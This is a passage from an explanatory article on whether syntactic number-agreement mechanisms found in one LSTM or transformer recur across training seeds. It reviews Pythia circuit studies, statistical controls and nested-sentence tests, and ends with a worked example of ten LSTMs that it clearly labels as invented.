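None of these studies includes a language model, so their findings may not apply to one. A researcher can easily use the same controls with LSTMs, by comparing two halves of one LSTM's activity and comparing trained LSTMs with untrained ones.

Long-range agreement requires a different kind of memory from the three-channel memory task, in which each new value replaces the old one on its channel. A short-range number unit also updates with each new noun, but a long-range unit has to keep the subject's number when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. The task of adding up one input and ignoring another is closer to this, except that a constant signal indicates which input counts. In a sentence, the network has to work out from the structure which noun the verb agrees with.

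Number is also a tiny part of what a language model represents, so comparing whole layers may reveal almost nothing about it. One solution is to take pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, subtract one sentence's network state from the other's at each word, and compare these differences across networks. In the one-against-two example, going from singular to plural changes b by 2, p by 1 and s by −1 when a subject's verb is still to come, and changes none of them otherwise. The differences in b therefore have a correlation of 1 with those in p and −1 with those in s. Subtracting the states isolates the number signal, but the comparison no longer distinguishes bipolar from unipolar coding.

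Fixed points are harder to use with language models. Finding them requires a constant input, but a language model receives a new word at every step, and repeating one word forever would be unlike anything in its training. The network also has to remember the subject's number for only a few words, so a number unit can work even if its value slowly decays to zero. Comparing number units' gates and memory values from the subject to the verb is more useful.

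Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a task as hard as predicting text should make the dynamics of different runs more alike and their weights less alike. But the only gated networks they tested were GRUs, not LSTMs, and only on the sine-wave task. Their harder tasks also placed more demands on the whole network, whereas agreement across an attractor noun affects few of the words in ordinary text. Two LSTMs could handle those words quite differently and still predict text about equally well.

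## Agreement mechanisms across training runs in transformers

Lakretz and colleagues speculate that LSTMs store number in so few units because of how their gates work. Each gate acts directly on the memory of one unit and affects other units only indirectly, so a simple feature such as number is easiest to protect if a single unit holds it. Earlier recurrent networks had no gates, and researchers in the 1980s and 1990s stressed how such networks spread information over many units. Lakretz and colleagues call for a direct test of their idea and note that language models without LSTM units might develop a different mechanism.

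Transformers provide an indirect test of whether LSTM gates cause sparse coding, because they have no gated memory cells. If transformers spread number over thousands of neurons, gates would be a plausible explanation for the two units in the English network. If transformers also use few neurons, something other than LSTM gates can produce sparse coding.

### How a transformer gets number from the subject to the verb

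An LSTM has a single memory that every new word can overwrite, whereas a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each word it has read. Each layer updates these lists using feed-forward neurons and attention heads. The neurons work on one word at a time, and some of them respond to plural nouns. The heads copy information from earlier words' lists to the current word's list. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head can copy the information that "keys" is plural to the list for "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. The model doesn't need a gate to stop "cabinet" from overwriting this information, but the head must copy from the right noun.

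### Ten runs of Pythia-410M

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks how number agreement develops in ten training runs of Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The test sentences begin with phrases like "the guard near the doctors". Up to step 512 of 143,000, every run preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, median accuracy was 96.9%.

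The researchers ranked the neurons active at the subject by an estimate of how strongly each one supports the correct verb. They then estimated how many top-ranked neurons a set needs for both its necessity and its sufficiency to reach 50%, testing only sets whose size was a power of two and interpolating between them. They scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency.

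In the table, L22 H11 is head 11 of layer 22, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

| Seed | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end | Its score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | L22 H11 | L22 H11 | 65.2% |
| 1 | 462 | 6 | L19 H15 | L19 H15 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | L23 H10 | L21 H9 | 33.9% |
| 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 30 | L23 H11 | L23 H0 | 52.5% |
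| 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 255 | L17 H8 | L22 H6 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 477 | 29 | L20 H15 | L20 H15 | 87.6% |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | L21 H6 | L22 H4 | 56.2% |
| 7 | 473 | 14 | L17 H3 | L17 H3 | 50.9% |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | L22 H7 | L16 H13 | 48.6% |
| 9 | 472 | 58 | L23 H1 | L16 H14 | 32.4% |

In the eight runs without loss spikes, the median number of neurons fell from about 470 to 14, out of 98,304 in the model, but the final counts still ranged from 6 to 58. In seeds 2 and 9, the count fell to 23 and 24, then roughly doubled by the end of training.

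The ten runs ended with ten different leading heads. This is unsurprising, because swapping heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output, and the same is true of LSTM units. If each run's leading head were chosen at random from the 128 heads in layers 16 to 23, all ten would differ about 70% of the time. The layers of the leading heads are more consistent across runs. All ten heads are in the last third of the network, on average 83% of the way through it.

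Runs also vary in how much they depend on the leading head, with scores from 32% to 88%. Among the eight runs without loss spikes, seeds 2 and 9 have both the weakest leading heads and the largest sets of neurons. If the two measures were unrelated, this overlap would occur one time in 28. Some runs may therefore concentrate number information in fewer components throughout the network while others spread it out, but this is only a hint because the pattern was noticed after seeing the results.

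It is unknown whether the six neurons in seed 1 have counterparts among the 58 in seed 9. Pairing neurons by their activity could answer this without training new models, because the Pythia models are public.

### Changes after agreement is learned

The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten runs, and the top three heads changed in all of them. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

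The neurons were more stable. In the median run, about 85% of the neurons in the smallest set also belonged to the sets at all the other checkpoints after step 8,000. So training mostly narrowed an existing group instead of forming a new one.

The two runs with loss spikes are exceptions, and they show that a network can replace nearly all the neurons it uses for agreement within a single run. In seed 3, the number of these neurons jumped around step 83,000 and then fell again, while agreement accuracy held up. None of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement around step 123,000. It relearned the task, but training ended before the set could shrink again, and only one of its earlier 35 neurons was among the final 255.

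He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied attention heads in ten runs of the smaller Pythia-160M. At the last word, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a partner sentence that required a different answer. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the partner's answer in more than 90% of cases. For agreement, their search found sufficient sets of two to four heads. Some runs may need fewer, because the search did not cover every combination.

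The runs differed more on a second task, the name-completion task that Gong and colleagues used. One head was enough in two runs, while the smallest set found in another run had five heads. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of sentences in one run and 23.6% in another, although all ten runs were at least 91% accurate.

On four tasks, He and colleagues compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points. In 106 of 161 cases, the size of the smallest set found changed for at least one of three thresholds. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a head whose success rate slips from 91% to 89% crosses the 90% threshold even if it works almost as before. Others were large. In the run they followed most closely, the success rate of the best single head on the name task fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, while the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

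Lakretz and colleagues examined only finished LSTMs, so differences between those networks may partly reflect how far each one's mechanism had developed. In Pythia, seeds 4 and 5 still needed 160 and 178 neurons at step 18,000, while the other eight runs needed 14 to 29. By the end of training, seed 5 needed only 29. If LSTMs also keep reorganising, some Italian networks with a unipolar number unit might have developed a bipolar one with more training, or the reverse.

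### The 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B

The most detailed account of agreement in these models comes from one run of the larger Pythia-1B. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 were mostly responsible for agreement. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the largest contributor, and it remained so until the end of training. The researchers also blocked one head at a time and measured how much of each neuron's effect disappeared. Many neurons whose effect first depended on a layer-15 head later depended on head 7 of layer 13.

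*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* then reduces the final mechanism to that head and 18 neurons. The researchers picked 21 candidate neurons, partly by hand, and removed three that made little difference. The remaining circuit has a sufficiency of 83%. The same head with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, over 6,000 times as many, has a sufficiency of 88%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the smaller circuit has a sufficiency of 82%.

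Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and all ten detect plural nouns. They are spread over layers 1 to 12, with no more than two in any layer. One in layer 5, for example, has an average activity of 3.31 for plural nouns, −0.10 for singular nouns and −0.11 for words that are not nouns. This is unipolar coding, as in 12 of the Italian LSTMs. A bipolar neuron like Italian unit 815 could hardly develop here, because the activation function in Pythia's feed-forward layers never gives a value below about −0.17. The activation function doesn't explain why the neurons detect plural instead of singular, but the model may treat singular as the default, since the ten smaller models all preferred singular verbs early in training.

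The other eight neurons act at the last word before the verb, after the head has copied the number there. Some respond to plural subjects and others to singular ones, so this part of the circuit resembles the English LSTM's separate plural and singular units. Five of the eight favour the wrong verb, and replacing their activity with its mean strengthens the preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

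The attention head outputs 256 values at each word, and a single direction in the space of those values has about as much effect on number agreement as the whole head. This direction need not line up with any one value, because the model applies no nonlinear function to the values individually.

The researchers built this circuit for only one run. For the ten runs of Pythia-410M, they report how many neurons matter but not what those neurons respond to. Other runs may also have plural detectors, but so far the evidence is a detailed finding from a single network, as it was for unit 776 in 2019.

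*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) also studies a single model, GPT-2 Small. The most influential head was again in a late layer, the last of 12. With a singular subject such as "Alice", a circuit of 12 heads was 65% accurate, against 70% for the full model. With plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads reached only 53%, against 88%. Africa suggests that feed-forward layers may carry part of the plural information, which would fit the plural detectors in Pythia-1B. But the plural subjects were pairs of names such as "Alice and Bob", so a detector of plural nouns might not respond to them. The search also added heads one at a time, so it could have missed useful combinations.

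### When and where attention heads develop

Trott studied a simpler component, heads that attend mainly to the previous word or word part, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged between about 512 and 2,000 training steps in all four sizes. The ten runs of Pythia-410M learned agreement during the same period, though nobody has shown that the two are connected. The heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models and attended more strongly to the previous position.

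For each network and checkpoint, Trott recorded the strongest attention from any head to the previous position. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures add little to the finding about timing, because any curves that start low and rise steeply in the same period will be highly correlated. The heads' locations varied more, and in the smallest model, for instance, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

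The agreement heads in Pythia-410M are also consistent in timing but vary in position. The evidence for them is stronger because it comes from interventions, not just attention patterns.

### Are gates responsible for sparse coding?

Llama 3.1 8B, like Pythia, codes number sparsely. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each word at which it matters, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other neurons were held at their mean activity. They needed about as many features from sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained specifically to break a model's activity into a small number of active parts.

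Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many components when they used the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the neurons. Each output is a weighted sum of neuron activities, whereas the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. They think this is why single neurons represent number so efficiently. Their explanation is a broader version of the gating conjecture, in which any operation that acts on each component separately can favour storing a feature in a few of them.

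Each feed-forward neuron in Llama has a kind of gate, because its activity is the product of two values. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may have made sparse coding easier. Unlike LSTM gates, these gates don't protect a stored value from later words. Pythia's feed-forward layers have no such gates but still encode number mostly in a few neurons, so sparse coding requires neither kind of gate.

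It is harder to say whether LSTMs code number more sparsely than transformers. On average, ablating two of 1,300 units (0.15%) brought the Italian LSTMs to chance on PS sentences. Among Pythia-410M runs without a loss spike, the median run needed 14 of 98,304 neurons (0.014%) to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. The LSTM count is lower but makes up a larger percentage of the total. However, the two criteria measure different effects, and the Pythia figure covers only neurons at the subject, leaving out the attention heads and the neurons that act just before the verb.

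The results therefore count against the idea that sparse coding requires gates, but they leave open whether gates make it more likely in a recurrent network. He and colleagues also trained 30 gated recurrent networks to track whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. Like grammatical number, this feature has only two values. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy, but at the 90% threshold ten needed two units to carry the value, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Gates evidently don't force a two-valued feature into a single unit. The experiment can't show whether they reduced the number of units, though, because it had no similar networks without gates.

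A direct test would be to train LSTMs and ungated recurrent networks on the same text, with 20 seeds each, and compare networks with similar agreement accuracy. But ungated networks may not reach the accuracy of LSTMs, and a weaker network could spread number information over more units simply because it has learned agreement less well.

A smaller change to the LSTM might avoid this problem. Each group of ten units could share one set of gates, while each unit kept its own candidate value. The network could still protect number from an attractor, but its gates would no longer favour one unit within a group over a mixture of all ten. If gates on single units cause sparse coding, number should spread over more units in these networks than in ordinary LSTMs. If it stays in one or two units, the cause is more likely to be the training process or the tanh function, which still acts on each unit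 separately.

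## Telling a consistent mechanism from an accident of one run

After searching every run, a researcher knows which units matter in each network, how much damage ablating them does and how their gates behave. Together, the runs can have one of four outcomes, illustrated here with 20 networks.

| Outcome | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern everywhere | All 20 hold the subject's number in one to three units with the same gate pattern | The mechanism is typical of this design and training |
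| A few recurring variants | 12 use unipolar units and 8 use bipolar ones | Training leads to a small number of solutions |
| Pattern missing in some runs | 14 have long-range number units and 6 do not | The mechanism is common, but agreement does not require it |
| No common pattern | The networks share little except their accuracy | The original finding describes one network |

The same networks can fit different rows depending on what has to match, so anyone who says networks learned the same units has to specify the criterion. The Italian networks are close to the first row when judged by gate pattern (19 of 20), but they belong in the second when judged by coding. Almost any set of networks would be in the last row if judged by unit number.

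Recurring variants have turned up elsewhere. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, cites work in which models close to the point of learning a skill fell into clusters that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. Averaging over such runs can produce a value that no network has. If half the networks have number units with a balance of 0.9 between their singular and plural values and the other half have 0.1, the average is 0.5.

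Apparent variants can also be two ends of a continuous range. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm networks, those whose typical unit reacted faster tended to share fewer units between the two fastest rhythms (correlation 0.45, p = 0.048). The evidence is weak, but it's a reason to plot the measurements before dividing networks into types.

A count such as 19 of 20 also needs a chance baseline and an upper limit for comparison. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 image models by 50 dimensions and scored how well each dimension matched a counterpart in the other models. They obtained the baseline by shuffling the images and the upper limit, about 0.84, from repeated runs on the same model. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, well short of a perfect match. Most models had some dimensions that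 recurred widely and others that hardly recurred. Because these models differed in architecture and training data, the scores don't show how much dimensions vary when only the seed changes, but the method would also suit a study of seeds.

A researcher can estimate a ceiling on how often the search will find number units by searching the same network twice with different sentences. Suppose the search detects number units in 90% of the networks that have them. If every network had the mechanism, the search would find it in about 18 of 20 networks on average, and would have only a 12% chance of finding it in all 20.

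### Runs that do not fit

A run without the expected units may have a different mechanism, but there are simpler explanations to check first.

**Poor training.** The training curve, perplexity, and accuracy on SP and PS sentences should show whether the network learned the task. Yamaguti and Nakamura excluded one additional network whose error stayed more than a thousand times higher than the level at which training normally stopped. Two of the 20 networks in their main set also missed that level, but only slightly, and they kept both. Those cases were easy to decide, but networks that fall between them need an exclusion rule set in advance.

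The second search described earlier can reveal backup units, which take over when the top units are held at zero. The researcher should repeat this search with mean ablation, because Ahmad and colleagues showed that the replacement value affects how strong this compensation appears.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes one network that worked differently from three others trained on the same task. All four were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained from different seeds on simple agreement sentences with up to three attractors. They reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy. Blocking the second layer's connection from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the networks, but the fourth kept working. In that network the first layer also carried some of the subject's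 number, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

Without the joint test, the fourth network would have looked like an exception. But the collapse by itself is weak evidence of a backup, because number can reach the verb position in this network only through attention, and blocking both direct connections leaves only indirect routes through other words. Blocking the first layer alone would show whether each layer can carry number to the verb position without the other.

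Suppose the rule requires accuracy to fall to 50% and a network narrowly misses, falling only to 53%. With 600 sentences, the standard error is about 2 points, so the network's true accuracy could easily be on either side of the threshold. Testing 2,400 new sentences halves the standard error. The researcher should also report how the count changes if the threshold moves by a few points.

Continuing the top-k ablation past ten units, with random sets of the same size for comparison, can test whether a network spreads grammatical number over many units. If accuracy falls slowly and reaches chance only after 40 units are ablated, while ablating 40 random units does little harm, the network probably spreads number widely.

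A network could use a different mechanism, in which number passes from one unit to another between subject and verb, as in the chain solutions that Qian and Pehlevan found in small memory networks. To test for this, the researcher can train a classifier to read number at each of the words in between, then apply it at all the others. If the same units hold number throughout, a classifier trained at one word should work at the others. If number moves between units, each classifier should work well only near the word it was trained on. Researchers need positive evidence like this to claim a different mechanism, because failing to find the same units could also mean that the search was poor.

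One Italian network lacked the usual gate pattern, but a few ablations were enough to reduce its accuracy to chance. It is therefore more likely to have a pattern close to the usual one, or a different mechanism, than to spread number agreement across many units.

### Controls for the verdict

Random units are a fair comparison only if they are about as active as the selected ones. Zeroing a unit whose output is already close to zero changes little, so a random set of mostly inactive units would make almost any selection look important. The random units should therefore come from the same layer as the selected ones and have outputs of similar size between the subject and the verb.

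Removing a random set can also do too much damage to be a fair comparison. In a bracket-matching task, Sharma and colleagues removed the eight directions of activity that best encoded the distance between brackets, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points. The two sets were matched in number of directions but not in amount of activity, so the random directions may have carried more of what the network needed.

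Applying the method to untrained networks tests whether it finds number units where there can be none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper gives a similar example for language models, in which a simple classifier, given the activity of a transformer with random weights, could partly predict whether a film review was positive.

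The same could happen with an LSTM. Its starting weights are so small that every gate is close to 0.5, so each unit loses about half of its memory at every word. In "the boys near the car", about an eighth of what a unit stored at "boys" remains after "car". The activity contains no noise, so a classifier reading 650 units may well recover number from that remainder. A high decoding score in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of learning unless it exceeds the scores of untrained networks. The smallest possible p-value from a comparison with 20 untrained networks is 1/21, or about 0.048.

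Untrained networks are less useful as a control for ablation, because their accuracy is already at chance and can't fall much further. Ablating random units in the trained network is the better comparison.

Testing a unit on new words and sentence types shows whether it handles agreement in general. For the 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports a sufficiency of 89% and 80% with two kinds of relative clause between subject and verb, and 78% with nothing between them. But adding an adverb badly weakened the same circuit, so testing on one new sentence type is not enough to show that a unit handles agreement in general.

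Comparing neighbouring checkpoints shows whether the result depends on when training stopped. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the agreement set at step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set at step 143,000. An LSTM unit that looks bipolar at one checkpoint and unipolar at the next is a poor basis for classifying the whole network.

Finally, before examining the runs, researchers should set rules for which networks are trained well enough, how units are selected, and when two units count as the same. Otherwise, they could adjust the rules until most networks fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework, and researchers do need to explore to find good rules. One solution is to explore two or three networks, write down the rules, and then count only new runs.

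### A prediction about behaviour

All the checks so far concern the inside of the network. A stronger test is to use the mechanism to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Lakretz and colleagues did this using sentences with two subjects and two verbs. If only one or two units can hold number across an attractor, they should be able to hold it for only one subject at a time, so the network should fail on a second long dependency nested inside the first.

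They compared four types of sentence in Italian. "Short" and "long" refer to the distance between the second subject and its verb.

| Type | Example in English | Prediction for the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves | Good |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | None |
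| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor |

In successive sentences, the first subject's verb ("says") has already appeared when the second subject arrives, so the long-range units are free again. In nested sentences, they still have to hold the number of "son". The short-range units may help with the inner verb in the short nested type, because its subject is the most recent noun. In the long nested type, "fathers" overwrites the number the short-range units held. The network is expected to do well on the outer verb in both nested types, even though that verb is further from its subject than the inner verb is.

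The successive sentences are a close control because, up to the inner verb, a long successive sentence differs from a long nested one by a single word, "says". If the attractor alone caused the errors, both types should be hard.

Lakretz and colleagues tested 4,096 sentences of each type, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. Unit 815, the original Italian network's top number unit, behaved as predicted. In successive sentences, its activity returned to about zero after the first verb, and the unit then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it held the first subject's number until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number.

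The network's errors also fitted the proposed mechanism. It made almost no errors on successive sentences. It did clearly better than chance on the outer verb in both types of nested sentence. It made many errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences, but still did better than chance. It got the inner verb wrong more often than right in long nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number.

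A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance. If the network had only lost the inner subject's number, it should have been right about half the time. Instead, it tended to make the inner verb agree with the outer subject, whose number the long-range unit was still storing. This mistake gives the right answer when both subjects have the same number, so it can be detected only in sentences where their numbers differ.

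Two unipolar units, as in the English network, would not solve the problem. Suppose the outer subject is singular and the inner one plural. The singular unit could store the outer subject's number and the plural unit the inner subject's, but both units would be active at the inner verb. The network would need another mechanism to match each number to its verb.

#### The test on all 20 networks

Lakretz and colleagues also ran the sentences through all 20 Italian networks. Performance on successive sentences was again nearly perfect. An appendix gives the error rates for nested sentences only as averages over the networks, which can hide exceptions. If 15 networks gave the wrong inner verb 80% of the time and five did so only 10% of the time, the average would still be above 60%.

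Separate results for each network would make the test much stronger. They would show whether networks with bipolar and unipolar units fail equally often, and whether the one network without the usual gate pattern fails at all. This would take little extra work because the networks are already trained.

#### Why shared failure is not proof

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, which has no LSTM units, on English versions of the nested sentences. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences. Adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", lowered their accuracy to below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. So networks with different mechanisms can fail in this same way.

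GPT-2 fell below chance only when a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns. All the models in the study made more errors when the correct verb was singular, so a preference for plural verbs, combined with the two plural nouns, might explain GPT-2's result. The English LSTM fell below chance there too, but also in the reverse condition, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. A preference for plural verbs can't explain that second failure, but a memory still holding the outer subject's number can.

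Networks trained on the same text could also fail in the same way because of that text, since long nested sentences are rare in ordinary writing. Lakretz and colleagues note that LSTMs trained on artificial languages with up to five levels of nesting failed on deeper sentences, so the limit may come partly from the training text. If so, 20 networks trained on the same Wikipedia articles would all fail on long nested sentences, whatever units they used.

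A failure is stronger evidence for the mechanism when networks without the mechanism rarely fail. Suppose a new network is equally likely to have the mechanism or lack it, and networks with it fail 95% of the time. If networks without it fail 10% of the time, a failure raises the probability of the mechanism from 50% to 90%. If those networks fail 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 61%. A success is more decisive, because it lowers the probability to 11% even in the second case.

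A better test would ablate the long-range units on nested sentences with a plural outer subject, a singular inner subject and a singular attractor. If these units cause the error by holding "plural", zeroing them should make the network *more* accurate on the inner verb and much less accurate on the outer one. Few other explanations predict that removing units would improve agreement. Lakretz and colleagues report ablations only for sentences with a single dependency.

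#### Italian speakers

The same study tested 61 Italian-speaking students, who read sentences one word at a time to detect violations. Like the networks, they made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. Unlike the original network, they stayed above chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, though only just (p = 0.028). In the network, the extra length increased the effect of mismatched subjects on the inner verb, but in the students the increase was not significant. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites Lampinen's finding that even trained people score near chance on the first few difficult nested sentences they meet, so the human advantage may depend on practice. The comparison provides little evidence about whether people use anything like a number unit.

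### A worked verdict on ten invented networks

The following example is invented. A researcher trains ten Italian LSTMs that differ only in their seeds, after writing down these rules:

- A run counts as trained if its perplexity is within 2 points of the median and its PS accuracy is at least 80%.
- A trained run has the mechanism if zeroing three units or fewer brings PS accuracy to 50% or below on new sentences, and at least one of those units shows the storage pattern in its gates.
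- Every network gets two searches, the second with the top unit held at zero.
- A number unit is bipolar if the smaller of its singular and plural memory values is at least half the size of the larger and has the opposite sign. Otherwise it is unipolar.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The ablation column shows accuracy with the top three units from the first search ablated, and the last column covers long nested sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

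| Run | Perplexity | PS, intact | PS, top three at zero | Storage pattern | Coding | Inner verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1 | 94 | 22 | Yes | Bipolar | 21 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 92 | 31 | Yes | Unipolar | 26 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 95 | 18 | Yes | Bipolar | 19 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 91 | 35 | Yes | Unipolar | 30 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 58 | 41 | Unclear | – | 44 |
| 6 | 45.2 | 93 | 27 | Yes | Unipolar | 24 |
| 7 | 45.4 | 92 | 81 | Yes | Unipolar | 27 |
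| 8 | 45.1 | 94 | 53 | Yes | Unipolar | 33 |
| 9 | 45.3 | 93 | 86 | No | – | 38 |
| 10 | 45.2 | 92 | 29 | Yes | Bipolar | 22 |

Six runs (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10) meet the rules at once. The other four need a diagnosis.

Run 5 fails both training criteria, so it drops out of the count but stays in the table. In run 7, the second search finds two backup units, and zeroing them together with the top unit lowers PS accuracy to 34%, so the run has the mechanism.

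Run 8 misses the threshold by 3 points and misses it again, at 54%, in a repeat with 2,400 new sentences, so it counts as a failure. In run 9, accuracy falls to chance only after 24 units are ablated, while ablating 24 random units of equal activity leaves it at 89%. A classifier trained to read number at the subject still works just before the verb, which suggests that the network holds number steadily but spreads it over many units.

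Seven of the nine networks have the mechanism. By the method used earlier for 19 of 20, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its frequency among trained runs is about 45%. If the threshold were 55%, run 8 would also pass and the bound would be about 57%. Of the seven networks, three have a bipolar unit and four have a unipolar one. The 95% interval for the bipolar share is about 10% to 82%, so the researcher can report both variants but can't say which is more common.

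All nine trained networks score below chance on the inner verb, as the mechanism predicts. But so does run 9, which lacks the mechanism, so scores on the nested sentences do not help distinguish networks that have the mechanism from those that don't.

The result combines two of the four outcomes: the pattern has two variants and is missing in some runs. It covers one design, one language and one training text. The researcher may write:

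We trained ten LSTMs of the same design on the same Italian text, and nine learned number agreement. In seven of those nine, zeroing three or fewer units reduced accuracy to chance or below on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. In each of the seven, at least one of these units held the subject's number until the verb. One of the other two networks narrowly missed this threshold, and the other spread number information across about 24 units.
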